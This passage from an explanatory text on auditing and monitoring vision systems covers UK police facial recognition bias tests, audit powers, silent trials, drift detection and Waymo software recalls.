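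The system can also abstain when its score is low. An X-ray system can pass a doubtful image to a doctor, whereas a car has to slow down or stop. Abstaining doesn't prevent confident mistakes, so if 30 of the detector's 80 misses on wet nights have scores in the doubtful range, the other 50 remain. Abstaining can also make a system much less useful, as in the Thai clinics where Google's software rejected 21% of the photographs.

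Human review can catch confident mistakes if people check high-scoring answers too, but that is expensive, and people tend to struggle with the same images as the vision system. Suppose the detector misses 40% of pedestrians on wet nights and a reviewer misses 10%. Both will miss 4% of pedestrians if their mistakes are independent, but 8% if the reviewer overlooks a fifth of the people the detector missed, perhaps because those people wore dark clothes on an unlit road. Reviewers also lose concentration when a system rarely fails, like the Uber operator who was looking at her phone.

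## Independent audits

The company in the hypothetical pedestrian detector example can run every test described so far itself, but it also chose the conditions, wrote the labels and has a launch date to meet. An audit is a test by outsiders, who can ask questions the developers never thought of, use images that weren't used to build the system, and report a bad result without losing a sale. Auditors still depend on others for money and access. In the fullest recent example, a laboratory found a serious failure in the face search system that UK police use, and the public learned of it more than a year after police chiefs did.

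### What each level of access allows

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can measure | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Error rates on the auditor's own images | The version, and often the scores behind the answers |
| Queries that also return scores | Error rates at every threshold | The threshold that operators use |
| The deployed version and its settings | Error rates for the system as people actually run it | The quality of the images users submit, and what they do with the answers |
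| Logs of real use | Which images people submit, how often they get an answer, and what they do next | Misses, and anything nobody recorded |
| Training images and the model's internals | Shortcuts, and test images the model has already seen | How people use the answers |

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru only needed to query the systems they tested. Outsiders can often audit systems this way without permission, but a company can update an online service at any time, so a second auditor may unknowingly test different software.

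A buyer may also be running a version that is years old, so an auditor who tests the latest one may learn little about the system in use. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police search used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, released in 2020, when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec says the upgrades greatly reduced bias. In NIST's tests, the software's false match rate for the worst-affected group fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in a 2024 one.

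### The steps of an audit

1. Write down the question and the result that would count as a failure, such as more than one false alert per 1,000 people in any group.
2. Record the version, threshold, camera and database size, and ask the operator to confirm that they match actual use.
3. Collect images that the developer has never had, with the consent of the people in them.
4. Run the system, count each kind of error for each group, and put a range on each rate. Look at strange results by eye, since some will be mistakes in the test.
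5. Send the results to the developer and the operator, with a deadline for their reply.
6. Publish the results and settings, whatever the reply.
7. Test again after any repair, preferably on new images.

The auditor should settle the right to publish before starting, because whoever commissioned the audit may not like the results.

These steps measure accuracy, but an audit can also examine whether a system's use is lawful and ethical, since a perfectly accurate system could still fail on those grounds. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) offers a tool that outsiders can use to make this judgment about police use of face recognition in England and Wales.

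### The UK police face search

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police submit a face from a source such as CCTV or a phone, and the software returns a list of similar faces from the database. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a facial recognition test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the design. The test used 3,914 photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some photographs were in the style of custody pictures, and others were selfies or snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly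 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men.

It ran two kinds of search. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a custody-style photograph of the volunteer, so the software should have found it. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of them. In the other 3,914 searches the volunteer wasn't in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. The table shows the percentage of searches that returned the true match, and the percentage that returned a false one:

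| Threshold | True match returned | False positive, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.90, an auditor would have found no false positives in any group. The software still missed some groups more than others at that threshold, finding 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

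The exact ratios between groups are unreliable because the 0.04% figure for white people has a standard error (the usual measure of chance variation) that is also 0.04%. This would happen if only one white volunteer had produced any false positives. The gap itself is clear, because the 95% range for Black women runs from about 5% to 15%.

The Home Office reports that at the operational setting, the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches for people in the database. It has not said what that setting is, but the true match rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the operational threshold must be about 0.80 or lower. If so, at least a tenth of the test searches for Black women who weren't in the database would have returned a wrong person. This is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's statement that the algorithm is more likely to include some groups wrongly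 "in a limited set of circumstances".

The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, which gives each search many more chances of a false match. Its composition is different too. White men made up 69% of the people in the arrest figures the laboratory cites, but only a sixth of its test database. If the real database resembles those arrests, the test probably understates how common false matches are and overstates the ratio between Black women and white men.

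A false match harms the person in the database whom police may suspect, not the person in the CCTV picture. The laboratory used its balanced database to calculate the demographics of the people who would be wrongly matched if police searched for faces in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list, although they accounted for about 1% of the arrests.

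### A higher threshold, for a month

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reconstructed what happened from internal police documents. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, from a review by the same laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order lasted only until the following month.

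The forces' complaint has some merit, since some of the lost leads were presumably correct. But on the laboratory's photographs, even raising the threshold from the lowest in the table to the highest loses only 8 true matches in 100. A fall from 56 to 14 therefore means either that most of the lost candidates were wrong, or that many were right but came from pictures much worse than the laboratory's, in which true matches score lower. Logs of real searches could settle this if they recorded which candidates other evidence later confirmed.

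Police pictures can be worse than the laboratory's, which were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, a review that included the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, reports that Police Scotland searched the national database 3,813 times in 2023–24. The BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* reports that only 2% of Police Scotland's image searches found a potential match, and that the review attributed this to inadequate custody photographs. Scotland may count matches differently, but the gap between 2% and 56% is a good reason to test with the pictures police have.

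The Home Office published the laboratory's results on 4 December 2025. The next day, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and has powers to investigate, complained that it had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO had gone over a year without knowing about the bias.

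### Whether staff review is enough

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every match. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer looks again, and police must find other evidence before they act. The internal documents give this some support, because by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

The laboratory tested only the software, so its results can't show how many false matches the reviewers would catch. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the whole process, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead, not evidence. Some acted without enough other checks, and in a small number of cases this led to "inappropriate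 investigative action". Users had also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports two more of the inspectorate's findings in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match, and they did not always log their use of the tool. Without a log, a person questioned because of a false match may never find out why, so the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that none occurred.

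An auditor could test the accuracy of the review process separately by slipping faces known not to be in the database into the ordinary workload and counting how often staff confirm a match. This would be a demanding test because the software picks the most similar strangers out of millions.

The inspectorate is outside the police forces, but in 2025 it urged them to "fully exploit" this kind of search, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. In Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, Scotland's commissioner, Brian Plastow, responds to claims of high accuracy in England and Wales by saying that police there are "really just marking their own homework". That criticism is unfair to the laboratory, which published damaging figures in detail, but it fits the year in which police and the Home Office decided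 who would hear about those figures.

### The Idemia and Corsight tests

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory tested on the same photographs in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the laboratory tested a Corsight system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. Volunteers had walked past cameras during five real police operations in London and Cardiff in 2022, about ten times each, and the laboratory ran Corsight's software on the recordings.

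Each company uses its own scale for scores, so the thresholds in this table can't be compared across columns:

| | Cognitec | Idemia | Corsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold with no false positives | 0.90 | 3500 | 63 |
| True matches found at that threshold | 92% | 100% | 83% |
| A looser threshold | 0.80 | 2010 | 40 |
| False positives there, everyone | 2.7% | 5% | 2.9% |
| A group with a significantly higher rate | Black women, 9.9% | Ages 21–29, 8.2% | Black women, 10.2% |

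Idemia's software made no errors of either kind at any threshold from 3052 to 3981, a large improvement on Cognitec's. However, only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so even with no false matches among them, the rule of three allows for up to about 5% of Black women to produce one. The test also used clear photographs, so it didn't measure how well the software works on blurred ones. The laboratory notes that operators may have to adjust the threshold for picture quality.

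In the laboratory's tests, Idemia's new algorithm for these searches found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women at a very strict threshold of 7727. At a loose threshold, it made more false matches among younger people than among those over 41. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the algorithm as "without bias", but that depends on police keeping the threshold in the right range, and last time they abandoned a safer threshold within weeks.

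The conclusion about Corsight is less well supported. The laboratory calls the system equitable at a threshold of 55, which some police operations have used, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts at that setting, from three people. With so few, the test could hardly have found a significant difference even if a large one existed, and a smaller test would be even easier to pass under this criterion.

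The false alert rate also depends on the size of the watchlist. The laboratory used a list of 180,000 faces and assumed that false alerts are proportional to the list's length. On that assumption, the estimated rate for Black women at a threshold of 50 is 0.27% with 18,000 faces on the list, which exceeds the 1 in 1,000 suggested in police guidance. Reducing the list to 1,800 faces lowers the estimate to 0.027%, which is within the suggested limit.

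Corsight's success rate at 55 also varied from 84% to 93% between days, slightly more than it varied between groups of people. All five days were bright and sunny, so the test doesn't show how well the system works in rain or after dark.

In December 2025, the Home Office expected to test the new algorithm in operational police work early in 2026. By November 2026, it was promising that forces could start adopting the algorithm in 2027. By then, police chiefs had known about the old algorithm's bias for more than two years.

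### Whether publishing names leads to repairs

*Gender Shades* had a faster effect. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated its test in August 2018 on systems from the three companies it had named, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM.

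The follow-up audit also tested two companies that the first study had left out. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. This suggests that companies fix the problems an auditor embarrasses them about and leave the rest.

That reading is plausible, but the study doesn't fully establish it. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so their figures don't show whether those two had improved since 2017. The named companies might have improved somewhat without the publicity. Both audits also used the same photographs, so the named companies could do better on the test than on other faces. Still, drops of that size in little over a year, in the group that the first audit had singled out, are hard to attribute to routine upgrades.

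In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Buolamwini and four colleagues warn that if an audit measures one task, companies may fix that task and leave similar failures elsewhere. A service could become much better at classifying the gender of darker-skinned women and stay poor at estimating their age. Customers might then take the improved score as a sign that the whole product is fair. The paper also points out that auditors can harm the people they mean to help, for example by collecting photos of their faces without consent.

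The police case has the same weakness. The laboratory measured the algorithm's error rates, and the Home Office responded by buying a better algorithm. Investigators still need to learn that a match isn't evidence, and forces still need to delete custody photographs they have kept for too long. Inspectors found these problems by examining people and records. But the laboratory's narrow test led to the replacement because its figures were hard to argue with, so it is better to add a broader audit to such a test than to replace the test with one.

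### Who can compel an audit

*Gender Shades* was possible because anyone could buy access to the services it tested, and the laboratory's tests were possible because public bodies commissioned them. When a company or police force refuses access, an auditor needs legal powers to get it, and these powers differ by country.

The EU's AI Act lets national authorities demand the documents and the training and test data for high-risk systems, which include most police face recognition. They can also demand the source code if documents and tests have not been enough. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for a technical test if the documents are not enough. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027. Data protection authorities already have separate powers to investigate. For most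 diagnostic software, an approved outside body must assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale and can make unannounced visits. None of these rules gives researchers or journalists a general right to test a system.

The UK's ICO can legally compel organisations to undergo inspections of how they handle personal data, although many of its audits are voluntary. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes its audits of police forces, including Leicestershire's use of database searches. Essex Police had already paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the audits found compliance "remains inconsistent overall". The Home Secretary can also order the inspectorate to examine a force. These powers are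 mainly useful for checking records and conduct, and don't provide routine laboratory testing of every algorithm that police buy.

The government plans to change this. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a single oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The government also says police tools must pass independent tests for bias. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asks what audit powers the body will have and whether it will have enough money and expertise. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced a parliamentary inquiry into police technology.

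The US has no general federal law that requires outside audits of vision systems, and developers choose whether to submit face recognition software to NIST. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices, but in the case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid it used this power after the harm had happened. In 2023 it accused the company of using face recognition that had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using such systems for security for five years.

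Washington State comes closer to a right to test. Its law on government use of face recognition requires agencies to buy only from suppliers that let independent testers measure accuracy for different groups of people. If the testers find large unfair differences, the supplier must produce a plan to reduce them. But the supplier chooses the technical means of access, so testers may only be able to query the system, without access to the agency's threshold or database.

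## Trial running and monitoring after release

An audit tests one version of a system on a selected set of images. After release, the hypothetical pedestrian detector will process millions of images of whatever the cars encounter, in streets and weather that keep changing. The company can limit the harm from undiscovered failures by first running the detector without letting it control anything, then releasing it to a few cars at a time, and continuously checking for signs of failure after that.

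### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a system processes live images alongside existing practice, but nobody sees or acts on its answers at the time. Staff later compare the answers with what happened.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which babies with a swollen kidney had a blockage. The model's AUC was 0.90 during development but 0.50, no better than guessing, on the first live patients, whose treatment did not depend on its predictions. The researchers found changes in the babies' ages, the format of the images, and the side on which blocked kidneys tended to occur. After they corrected for these changes, the model's AUC was 0.85–0.91 on two further sets of live patients.

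Held-out images from the original collection could not have exposed this failure. A silent trial uses current patients and scanners, along with the actual file-transfer software.

A hospital can get part of the benefit of a trial run by running the system on its archived images. Clarisse de Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial breast-screening system on past mammograms from a British screening programme. At the threshold set in advance, the system would have called back 48% of the women for more tests, while the programme had called back 5%. A new threshold reduced the system's rate to 13%. The rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray machines, so each software version needed its own threshold.

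In a car, the driver's actions can serve as rough labels. If the driver brakes hard when the detector detects nobody ahead, the car can save the recording for someone to check. This method won't catch pedestrians whom both the driver and the detector miss. It also can't show how people would respond to the system's decisions, since the system isn't making any.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release shows how people respond while exposing only a few of them to the risk. Google's eye-disease software, for example, did well on good photographs, but Thai nurses had to deal with patients whose photographs it rejected. Waymo tests first on closed courses and then in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

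Each stage has to be long enough for failures to appear. Suppose the invented detector has a dangerous failure once every 100,000 km on average, and each car drives 200 km a day. If the company releases it to 2,000 cars at once, it will have about four such failures a day. If it starts with 20 cars for two weeks, they will cover 56,000 km and have a 43% chance of at least one failure. A second two-week stage with 200 cars would almost certainly produce at least one failure, and five or six on average.

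Those figures assume that the early cars meet the same conditions as the later ones. A trial in July includes no snow and few school buses. The company should therefore choose the places and months for each stage from its list of conditions, and decide beforehand which events will stop the expansion. It should also keep some cars on the old software in the same places, because otherwise it can't separate the effect of the new software from that of a wet month.

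### Detecting changed images

Once the system is in general use, labels become scarce, but the images themselves can show that conditions have changed. A two-sample test asks whether two sets of images could plausibly have come from the same source. One version works like this:

1. Take the embeddings of 500 images from the release test and 500 from this week.
2. Measure how far apart the two sets are, for example by the distance between their averages.
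3. Mix all 1,000 together, split them at random into two sets of 500, and measure again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the random ones, conclude that the images have changed.

A team can also train a small model to tell old images from new ones. If the model beats guessing on images it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ. In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared many tests for such differences and found that they worked best overall when applied to a classifier's output scores.

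Repeating a test every week will eventually produce a false alarm. Control charts, which factories use to monitor machines, are made for repeated checks. One kind keeps a running total of small deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

Here zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which today's measurement, such as average brightness, exceeds its usual level. The chart raises an alarm when S passes 5, and a second total does the same for measurements below the usual level. If brightness rises by one standard deviation and stays there, S grows by about 0.5 a day and reaches the limit in about ten days. A simpler chart, which raises an alarm only when a single day's measurement is at least three standard deviations from normal, would take about 44 days on average to detect the same change. Both raise a false alarm roughly once every 12 to 15 months if the days are independent. Weather lasts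 for several days, so measurements from street images are not independent, and a real chart would need a higher limit.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested drift detection on chest X-rays in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024). They used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural change and created others by altering the mix of patients. The model's measured performance stayed about the same when COVID-19 arrived, so a hospital that monitored only performance would have missed a new disease among its patients. Of the three detection methods, the two that used the model's predictions detected this change, and the one that used only compressed images did not. Detection of the artificial changes depended heavily on the number of images and on which patient characteristic had changed.

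Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) found a similar dependence in 130,486 photographs of the retina. With 1,000 images, a model trained to tell old images from new ones always detected a change in image quality or in how many patients had other illnesses. The model needed more than 30,000 images to detect a change in the proportion of women. Changes in the mix of patients can matter, because their disease model found between 50% and 79% of the patients who needed a referral, depending on ethnicity.

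The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. If more patients have the disease, the model may need no repair, whereas a new scanner may require a new threshold. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to distinguish these causes without labels. The method gave promising results on X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

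Drift detection has a more basic limit for finding unknown failures, because it only detects new conditions. If the vision system missed pedestrians on wet nights during testing and still misses them at the same rate, drift detection won't raise an alarm. It also won't detect a fault introduced by a software update if the streets stay the same.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled images. A team uses labelled test images to set a confidence threshold so that the share of images below it equals the model's error rate. The estimated accuracy is the share of new images above that threshold.

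One method uses a detector's confidence scores to estimate its accuracy on new images. It sets a threshold so that the number of test images scoring below it equals the number the detector got wrong. The invented detector was wrong on 374 of 10,000 test images. Suppose it gives each image one overall confidence score, and 374 images score below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62, and if 600 of next month's 10,000 images score below it, the estimated accuracy is 94%. On a range of image collections, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

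It fails when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose that wet nights rise from 2% of the images to 20%, with the same error rates as before. The true error rate becomes 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 3% = 10.4%, so accuracy falls from 96.3% to 89.6%. The estimate depends on how many of the 200 wet-night test images scored below the threshold:

| Wet-night test images below the threshold | Estimated accuracy next month | True accuracy |
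|---|---|---|
| 30 of 200 | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| None | 96.9% | 89.6% |

In the second row, the estimate rises while the detector gets much worse, because the new images replace some that the detector used to be unsure about. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images without assuming something about how the images have changed. A falling estimate is therefore a good reason to check the detector, but a steady estimate is poor evidence that the detector is still accurate.

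### Reviewing random samples

The remaining option is to have people check a random sample, which is slow when failures are rare. If the detector fails in 1 of 10,000 frames, a sample of 1,000 frames has a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10% chance of including a failure. By the rule of three, a 95% chance requires about 30,000 frames, which would take about 42 hours to review at five seconds each.

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 frames, a camera that records ten frames a second would average one failure every 17 minutes. In practice the failures would come in runs. One three-second miss in every eight hours of driving gives about the same rate, and three seconds is long enough to hit someone. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing, so reviewers should take single frames from many different drives.

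The company can improve its odds of catching a failure by sampling some conditions more heavily. Suppose all the failures occur on wet nights, which make up 2% of frames and can be identified from the wiper switch and the clock. The failure rate on wet nights is 1 in 200, so 500 frames from wet nights have a 92% chance of including a failure. The other 500 frames should come from all conditions, because heavier sampling works only for conditions that somebody has thought to record.

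### Complaints, near misses and second sensors

Users, bystanders and other instruments supply evidence that is easy to collect. A single complaint can start an inquiry. In September 2026, a member of the public petitioned the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones and linking to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that 16 days later the agency opened a review of about 1,000 vehicles to decide whether to investigate.

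Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they reveal a pattern sooner. Useful triggers include hard braking, a sudden swerve, a remote operator stepping in, and a pedestrian who appears in the detector's output only when already close. In the last case, an engineer can trace the pedestrian back through earlier frames to see when the detector should have responded.

A second sensor can catch confident mistakes because it doesn't depend on the model's score. A car can save a recording whenever lidar or radar detects an object where the camera system reports nothing. Similarly, a later CT scan can show what the software missed on an X-ray. But only some patients get a scan, often because a doctor already suspected something, so the failure rate among them won't apply to everyone. Heavy rain can also disturb a camera and lidar at the same time.

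### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is an optical sensor, not a learned vision system, but its history shows how long a failure can persist when nobody compares two measurements by group. The device clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Skin pigment and blood both absorb some of this light. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two colours differently from blood that doesn't, and the device converts the ratio of the two absorptions to an oxygen level using a formula fitted to volunteers.

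Hospitals often take a blood sample too, which gives a more reliable value. Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, matched oximeter readings with blood tests taken within ten minutes. They looked at readings of 92–96%, which usually reassure staff. At one university hospital, the blood test showed an oxygen level below 88% for 11.7% of these readings in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients. In data from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

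As early as 1990, Jubran and Tobin reported that an oximeter reading of 92% was a safe target for white patients on ventilators, but that Black patients with the same reading often had low oxygen. In 2005, Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus found in a laboratory study that oximeters read too high in people with dark skin when oxygen was low. Yet under its 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still accepted a test on ten people, two of them with dark skin. In January 2025 the agency proposed testing on about 150 people with a wide range of skin tones.

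The blood tests that exposed the problem were already in hospital records. Ordinary use produced no complaints because a falsely normal reading looks the same as a correct one. A hospital that runs a learned vision system may have similar evidence in its files, such as biopsy results and later scans, and could compare it with the system's outputs every month.

### Driverless-car recalls

In the United States, a carmaker has to file a recall for a safety defect even if the repair is a software update that takes effect overnight. The filings give an unusually detailed record of failures that testing had missed. Waymo owns its cars, so it can watch and update all of them. These are its recalls from 2024 to 2026:

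| Filed | Fault | How it surfaced | Vehicles | After the first fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mispredicted a pickup towed at an angle | Two collisions with the same pickup | 444 | No later recall for it |
| June 2024 | Drove into a utility pole | One crash | 672 | No later recall for it |
| May 2025 | Hit chains and gates | 16 collisions and an NHTSA inquiry | 1,212 | Much lower risk, according to Waymo |
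| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | Waymo's monitoring, television and school records | 3,067 | More violations |
| May 2026 | Entered floodwater on faster roads | One event | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars run |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | At least 13 entries | 3,871 | More incidents |
| November 2026 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents | 4,488 | No final fix yet |
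| November 2026 | Mishandled a police officer's directions | One collision | 4,488 | Too early to tell |

The vehicle counts include every car that had the software, whether or not it misbehaved. Cars with the same software have the same failure modes, so they are more likely than two human drivers to make the same mistake. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how one Waymo hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle, and a second Waymo hit the same pickup several minutes later.

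Several of these faults lay outside perception. In the flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. The pole crash was closer to a vision failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) states that the perception system gave the pole a "low damage score", as if hitting it would do little harm. Waymo changed both the software and the map. *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) argues that the map had contained no error, since the whole alley was drivable, so changing the map was only a workaround. The map change does not help the car avoid poles that no one has mapped.

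Waymo's collisions with chains and gates took longest to resolve. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists sixteen of them between December 2022 and December 2024. The agency knew of seven when it asked Waymo for information in May 2024. Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on it, but the agency learned of the other nine only because it asked.

Amazon's Zoox also recalled 270 robotaxis for an update in May 2025 after one collided with a car in Las Vegas. In December 2025 it recalled 332 after its own monitoring found 62 instances of vehicles crossing the centre line near junctions, none of which caused a crash.

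#### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo's cars came to break this rule. The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. Together, the feature and the change could lead the software to classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it and make the car drive on, though each may have looked harmless on its own.

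Most cars had the new release by mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. The same month, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, as WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* recounts. The broadcast led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. NHTSA judged that other incidents had probably already happened, because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

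Many American school buses carry cameras that film cars passing them illegally, and the school district in Austin, Texas, used them to document 19 violations by Waymo cars. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. By then Waymo had rolled out a fix in steps between 5 and 17 November.

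The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. This check was meant to resolve the software's uncertainty, but the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

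In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus violations it had counted came after the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

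The fix didn't end the problem, but the count alone can't show that it had no effect. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the fix was complete. The later period was longer, and Waymo was driving more miles. The rate per encounter with a stopped bus would show whether the fix helped. To calculate it, Waymo would need to count the buses its cars stopped for correctly as well as those they passed.

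#### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's first repair to how its cars handled construction zones failed within a month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in April 2026 in which Waymos drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised another hazard.

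Waymo then updated the software to recognise construction zones better, slow down in them and give them higher priority. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. From 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway trips everywhere. This was the second halt in California that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

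Nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane events in the latest recall. Waymo's good overall crash record did not rule out this kind of failure. The repeated incidents suggest that each repair worked better on the kinds of closure Waymo had already encountered, such as a ramp closure marked by signs, than on new kinds.

The other November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had updated the cars by 6 November. The failure depends on what the system does when someone disappears from view, so testing it on still photographs of police officers would not have revealed the problem.

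### Reporting duties in late 2026

NHTSA issued its standing order on crash reporting in 2021 and last amended it in June 2025. It applies if an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. The company must report within five days of learning that the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. After a Waymo struck a child near a California school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and submitted the formal report five days later.

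The order covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. This is partly why a television station and a school district played such a large role. A carmaker must also notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, but it makes that decision itself unless the agency intervenes.

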